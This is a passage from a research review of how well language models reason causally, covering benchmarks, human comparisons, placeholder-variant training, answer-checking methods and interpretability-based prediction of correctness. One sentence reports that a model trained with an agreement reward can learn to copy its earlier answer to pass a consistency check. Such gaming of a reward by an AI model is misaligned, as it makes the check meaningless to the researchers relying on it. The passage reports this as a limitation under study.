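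The very large drops on CRASS and e-CARE are harder to interpret, because some of the drop must come from deleting information that the answer depends on. CLadder questions contain the numbers needed for the answer, whereas everyday questions rely on the reader knowing what the objects are. Suppose a question asks what would have happened if a glass had landed on a mattress instead of a stone floor. Once X₁, X₂ and X₃ replace the three nouns, even a perfect causal reasoner can't tell whether X₁ would have broken.

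The replacement also garbled some of the CLadder questions. Yu and Zhou print the three cases in which Qwen2.5-14B lost the most confidence when it switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The sister question became "Will X₃ a sister increase the chance of low X₂?" Another asks whether "X₂ coffee" makes an alarm more likely to ring, but its figures are still about people who "drink coffee". The third, as printed, asks about the wrong variable. Yu and Zhou argue that bad grammar can't explain the overall pattern, and they may be right, but these three cases are poor examples of a model failing to reason.

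Most of the models also had to answer immediately, without reasoning first. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, lost only 3 points on CLadder and about 15 on each of the other benchmarks, although about a fifth of its outputs contained no valid answer. *Vernier* (Yu, 2026), a follow-up paper, reports that the original models' gaps were small on larger samples of CLadder questions, with confidence intervals that included zero. This may be partly because the mix of questions was different, since only the interventional questions had shown a sizeable drop before.

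### Models and people on the same problems

*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) used a much simpler causal structure, in which either of two independent causes can produce an effect. It compared more than 20 models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and several versions of Gemini 2.5, with 48 university students on 11 questions. It gave the models the problems with real variable names from economics, sociology and weather, and again with random ten-character strings. Some versions also contained irrelevant text.

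The problems state no probabilities, so there is no single correct number. Instead, the researchers looked for patterns that any sensible set of numbers should follow. One is explaining away. If a lawn is wet and we learn that the sprinkler was on, rain becomes less likely, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water. Dettki and colleagues measured this as

P(rain∣wet, sprinkler off) − P(rain∣wet, sprinkler on)

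The difference was about 0.1 for the students and much larger for most models. Unlike most models, the students also tended to let one cause affect their estimate of the other when they knew nothing about the effect, which is a mistake if the causes are independent.

These differences don't all count against the students. Dettki and colleagues fitted each set of answers with a formula in which b is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect, and m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the two causes:

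P(effect∣C₁, C₂) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

C₁ and C₂ are 1 if the cause is present and 0 if absent, and b is the probability of a wet lawn when both are absent. Suppose both causes have a strength of 0.8 and each is present half the time. If the lawn is wet and b is 0.1, the probability of rain is 0.35 lower when the other cause is present than when it is absent. If b is 0.5, the difference is 0.12, close to the students' figure. Someone who suspects that a neighbour may have watered the lawn should therefore explain away less. The fits suggest that the students allowed for unmentioned causes, while most models treated the stated causes as nearly the whole explanation. This makes a model consistent, but it would be a poor approach in a hospital with hidden confounders.

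Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same pattern of answers under every condition, including random names and irrelevant text. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, gave much less stable answers when it had to respond immediately, and more stable ones when it reasoned step by step. So at least one 2025 model could use a causal structure from the prompt without help from familiar names, though the structure had only two arrows, both stated in the prompt. Dettki and colleagues have no human data for the random names, so we don't know whether the students' answers would have been as stable.

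### Findings that defy common sense

When some daycare centres started fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late. The fine seems to have turned a moral obligation into a service they could buy. The benchmark by He contains 40 published findings about the effects of policies and other events, and 21 of them are counter-intuitive like this one. He tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on these findings, using five prompt styles and ten repetitions, for a total of 8,000 trials.

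The models got almost every yes-or-no question right. The informative cases are the 26 in which they had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change.

| Model | All 26 cases | The 8 counter-intuitive ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.6% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.7% | 43.2% |

Only GPT-4.1 did worse on the counter-intuitive cases. The averages include results from a prompt with a made-up claim that analysts agreed the policy had no effect, and accuracy on the 26 cases fell to 34% with that prompt. Some of the errors are therefore signs that the models deferred to the prompt, rather than that common sense overrode the evidence.

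The study's main result concerns step-by-step reasoning. The figures for the other 18 cases in this table follow from the reported averages.

| Prompt | Counter-intuitive cases | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 70% | 73% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 84% | 97% |

Reasoning helped in both groups, but less when the finding was counter-intuitive. In the statistical model, it multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 17 for obvious findings and by about 5 for counter-intuitive ones. He suggests that the reasoning starts from the intuition that causes the error, and that later steps only partly correct it. Repeating a question ten times and taking the majority answer hardly helped, so the models were consistently making the same mistakes.

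There are only eight cases, though, and two of them account for much of the difficulty. Across all models and prompts, accuracy was 39% for the daycare fines and 38% for a finding that laws allowing people to carry concealed guns increase violent crime. Accuracy on the other six averaged about 79%, higher than the 68% for obvious findings. Researchers still dispute the effect of the gun laws, so a model's training text probably contains both answers.

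He also tested the parrot hypothesis by checking whether models did better on more famous studies. Citation counts had no detectable effect on accuracy. He concludes that the models have the relevant knowledge but fail to reason with it. The citation result is weak evidence against parroting, because all 40 findings were prominent enough to be in the training data, which leaves little variation in fame to test. Citations also count only academic papers, while a model may have learned much more from popular articles about what fines usually do.

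The benchmark's questions contain no data from which to work out the answer. The causal structure alone doesn't show how the parents would respond to the fines, because fines could plausibly deter them or relieve their guilt. To answer correctly, a model has to recall the study or estimate which effect is stronger. The benchmark therefore tests whether a specific memory can override a general association, an ability that matters for policy advice but isn't causal inference.

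Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, looked for an effect of memory more directly. They asked seven small models, including Pythia, GPT-J and Dolly, whether sentences from medical abstracts stated a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or neither. The models trained on some of these abstracts did no better on those than on newer abstracts. But they scored close to the 25% they would get by guessing, so this result is weak evidence about models that can do the task.

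### Reasoning from an unfamiliar text

A fairer test supplies the evidence and makes outside knowledge useless. For *METER*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 4,145 short passages that each describe a cause and its effect. To exclude causal links that models might already have learned, they asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a large Qwen3 model about each pair without the passage, and kept a pair only if all three answered that it had no causal link. Each passage has three multiple-choice questions: what caused an event, what a new action would do, and what would have happened if something had been different.

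| | Stated cause | New action | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 78.0% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.0% | 53.5% | 43.3% |
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

A few worked examples in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's scores to 84.7% on new actions and 77.5% on counterfactuals, still well below people. The first column mostly measures reading, because the passage states or implies the cause. A model with 4 billion parameters did almost as well there as much larger ones. For the other two, a model must apply the stated mechanism to a situation the passage doesn't describe.

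The wrong options were of four kinds, so the researchers could tell what sort of mistake each model made. When Gemini 3 Flash got the cause of an event wrong, it most often chose something from the passage that was true but irrelevant. On the counterfactual questions, half of its errors were claims that the passage didn't support. For example, a hospital report might state that a procedure reopens blocked arteries, which supports the answer that blood flow will return but not the answer that mortality will halve, however plausible that sounds to someone who has read about heart disease.

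Such errors seem to occur when training associations fill gaps in the evidence. Li and colleagues found some support for this inside Qwen3-4B by measuring how strongly one part of the prompt influences the processing of another. The relevant sentences had less influence on the chosen option in the two harder kinds of question, even when the model answered correctly.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the answer key for the harder questions, and people then checked and edited it, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable answers that differ from the key. People agreed with the key at least 91% of the time, which limits how common this can be.

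### Training on both versions

If a model relies on names, its developers can train it on examples in which the names vary and the answer stays the same. Yu's *Vernier* does this with 1,500 CLadder questions, each in its original form and with placeholders. These are the results on 200 new questions:

| Model | Original names, before and after | Placeholders, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63% → 87% | 55% → 89% |
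| Qwen2.5-14B | 62% → 96% | 58% → 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% → 95% | 52% → 95% |

Training Qwen2.5-7B on the original questions alone slightly widened the gap between the two versions, from 8 points to 9.5. As with the coloured digits, more data helped only if it varied in the feature that misled the model. The method also penalised the model for answering the two versions differently, but the paired examples produced most of the improvement.

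CLadder's questions come from a generator, so the models may have learned the generator's formulas rather than a general method. Results on other benchmarks suggest the training only partly transferred. The gap on CRASS fell from 35 to 24 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27 to 17 for Qwen2.5-14B, but the gap on e-CARE hardly changed. Neither benchmark supplies the numbers that CLadder does, so we shouldn't expect these gaps to close completely.

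Yu also tested whether the placeholders made the untrained models lose information or just use it differently. Yu copied Qwen2.5-7B's internal state at the end of the original question into its processing of the renamed one. The model then repeated its original answer 97% of the time, compared with 69% when the copied state came from an unrelated question. Yu also trained a simple classifier to recognise a story's variable names from the model's internal state on the original question. On the renamed versions, which no longer contained those names, the classifier was right 48% of the time before the model was trained and 70% afterwards.

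Yu concludes that the model still had the relevant content and read it out differently. The results fit this account, but other words in a story can reveal its subject, and a model can recognise that a question is about alarm clocks without knowing the answer.

*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) addresses the shortage of training questions with known answers by building increasingly complex causal simulators that can generate both the questions and the answers.

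### Checking the answers

Other remedies check the model's output without changing the model. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called *double counterfactual consistency*. The model answers a question, changes something in the question and answers again, then undoes the change and answers a third time. If the first and third answers differ, the software discards the attempt and tries again. The process took about four attempts on average.

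Suppose a problem says that Ann has five apples and buys three more. The model should answer 8, then 9 if the problem is changed so that she buys four, for example, then 8 again when the number returns to three. The method needs no answer key, but it doesn't check the middle answer, so a model that answered 8, 12 and 8 would pass, as would one that copied its first answer. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a model can learn to copy when they use agreement as a training reward, and they stop training early to limit this.

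Lin and colleagues tested small versions of Llama 3, Phi and Qwen3. Accuracy rose on school mathematics problems with an added condition or an irrelevant fact. However, the Qwen models improved on problems with an irrelevant fact only when the prompt left out worked examples, which seemed to disrupt the models' usual way of reasoning. On programming questions with a counterfactual change, the Llama models improved and the others got worse. Accuracy on the original mathematics problems rose little or not at all. The researchers think the models have memorised many of those problems, in which case a better method of reasoning can't add much.

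*When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) presents CALVER, which checks answers against a causal graph. A common way to improve a model's accuracy is to sample several answers and take the most frequent one. This can fail for causal questions that have several right answers, such as which variables an analyst should adjust for. Suppose a model gives a valid answer 60% of the time, divided equally among four valid sets of variables, and the same wrong answer the other 40%. Each valid set gets about 15% of the votes, so the wrong answer tends to win, and taking more samples makes this more likely. Yet eight samples include at least one valid answer more than 99.9% of the time.

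CALVER picks an answer by applying Pearl's graphical rules to each sample. Vaidya and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and on Mistral NeMo 12B. On questions with several valid answers, it chose a correct one 42.1% of the time, while majority voting and three other selection methods were right about 30% of the time or less. With a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to use the required format, CALVER's accuracy rose from 45% with eight samples to 58% with 32, while voting reached 33%.

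On these questions, the software that chose the answers and the software that graded them applied the same rule to the same graph, so the comparison mainly shows that the models often produced a valid answer that voting missed. Tests in which a model had to build the graph from a written description are more informative. When published networks were described in natural stories, the models recovered the exact graph only 34% of the time, but CALVER still beat voting by 51% to 33%. A graph with errors can still have the right arrows for a given question.

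When a model can extract the graph reliably, it is better to extract it once and have ordinary software calculate the answer. In a separate test, this method got 93% right when the text listed the arrows, compared with 84% for checking each sample. The two methods did about equally well on natural stories. In both, the language model supplies the candidates or the graph, and software does the causal inference. That may be enough for a designer who wants a reliable answer, but the results aren't evidence that the model itself reasons causally.

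Checkers can also correct the benchmarks. A benchmark that compares text with a single listed answer can mark a valid answer wrong, so *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the do-calculus to test whether an answer follows from the graph. When Vaidya and colleagues checked one set of CALVER's choices, 11 of the 21 valid answers differed from the benchmark's listed answer. Some of the low scores for language models may therefore be too low.

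### Predicting when a model will be right

All these tests evaluate a model by its answers. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) instead studied which of a model's internal features predict whether its answer will be correct after a distribution shift.

In one of their five tasks, a model has to say whether an item's price lies between two limits. A systematic solution would compare the price with each limit, then combine the results. The researchers look for parts of the network that store these intermediate results. They copy the contents of a candidate part from the model's run on one question into its run on another. If the answer changes as it would under the systematic solution, that part plays the expected causal role.

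They then give the model unfamiliar questions, such as ones with a lira sign instead of a dollar sign. To predict whether the model answered one correctly, they copy the intermediate result from that question into several questions that the model is known to answer correctly. If the model keeps producing the answer it gave to the unfamiliar question, it is probably using the same mechanism as before, and the answer is probably right.

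The researchers scored each method by how well it ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. In familiar conditions, the causal features did about as well as the model's confidence or slightly better. Under distribution shift, they did clearly better than both confidence and internal features chosen without regard to their causal role. The best causal method improved the average score under shift by 13.84% over earlier methods.

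This result is a small-scale example of the report's original hypothesis, because a predictor based on the causes of a model's output transferred better than one based on features that only correlate with it. The causes here are parts of a network, and researchers can intervene on a network as often as they like, which they can't do with patients. The method also requires someone to work out the mechanism first. And a mechanism that causes a model's answers could itself be a training association. If a network used the word "sister" to answer the cholesterol question, its answer would still have a real internal cause. Huang and colleagues deal with this by starting from a mechanism that solves the task, so their method can detect when a model has stopped using a good solution, but someone has to specify what counts as one.
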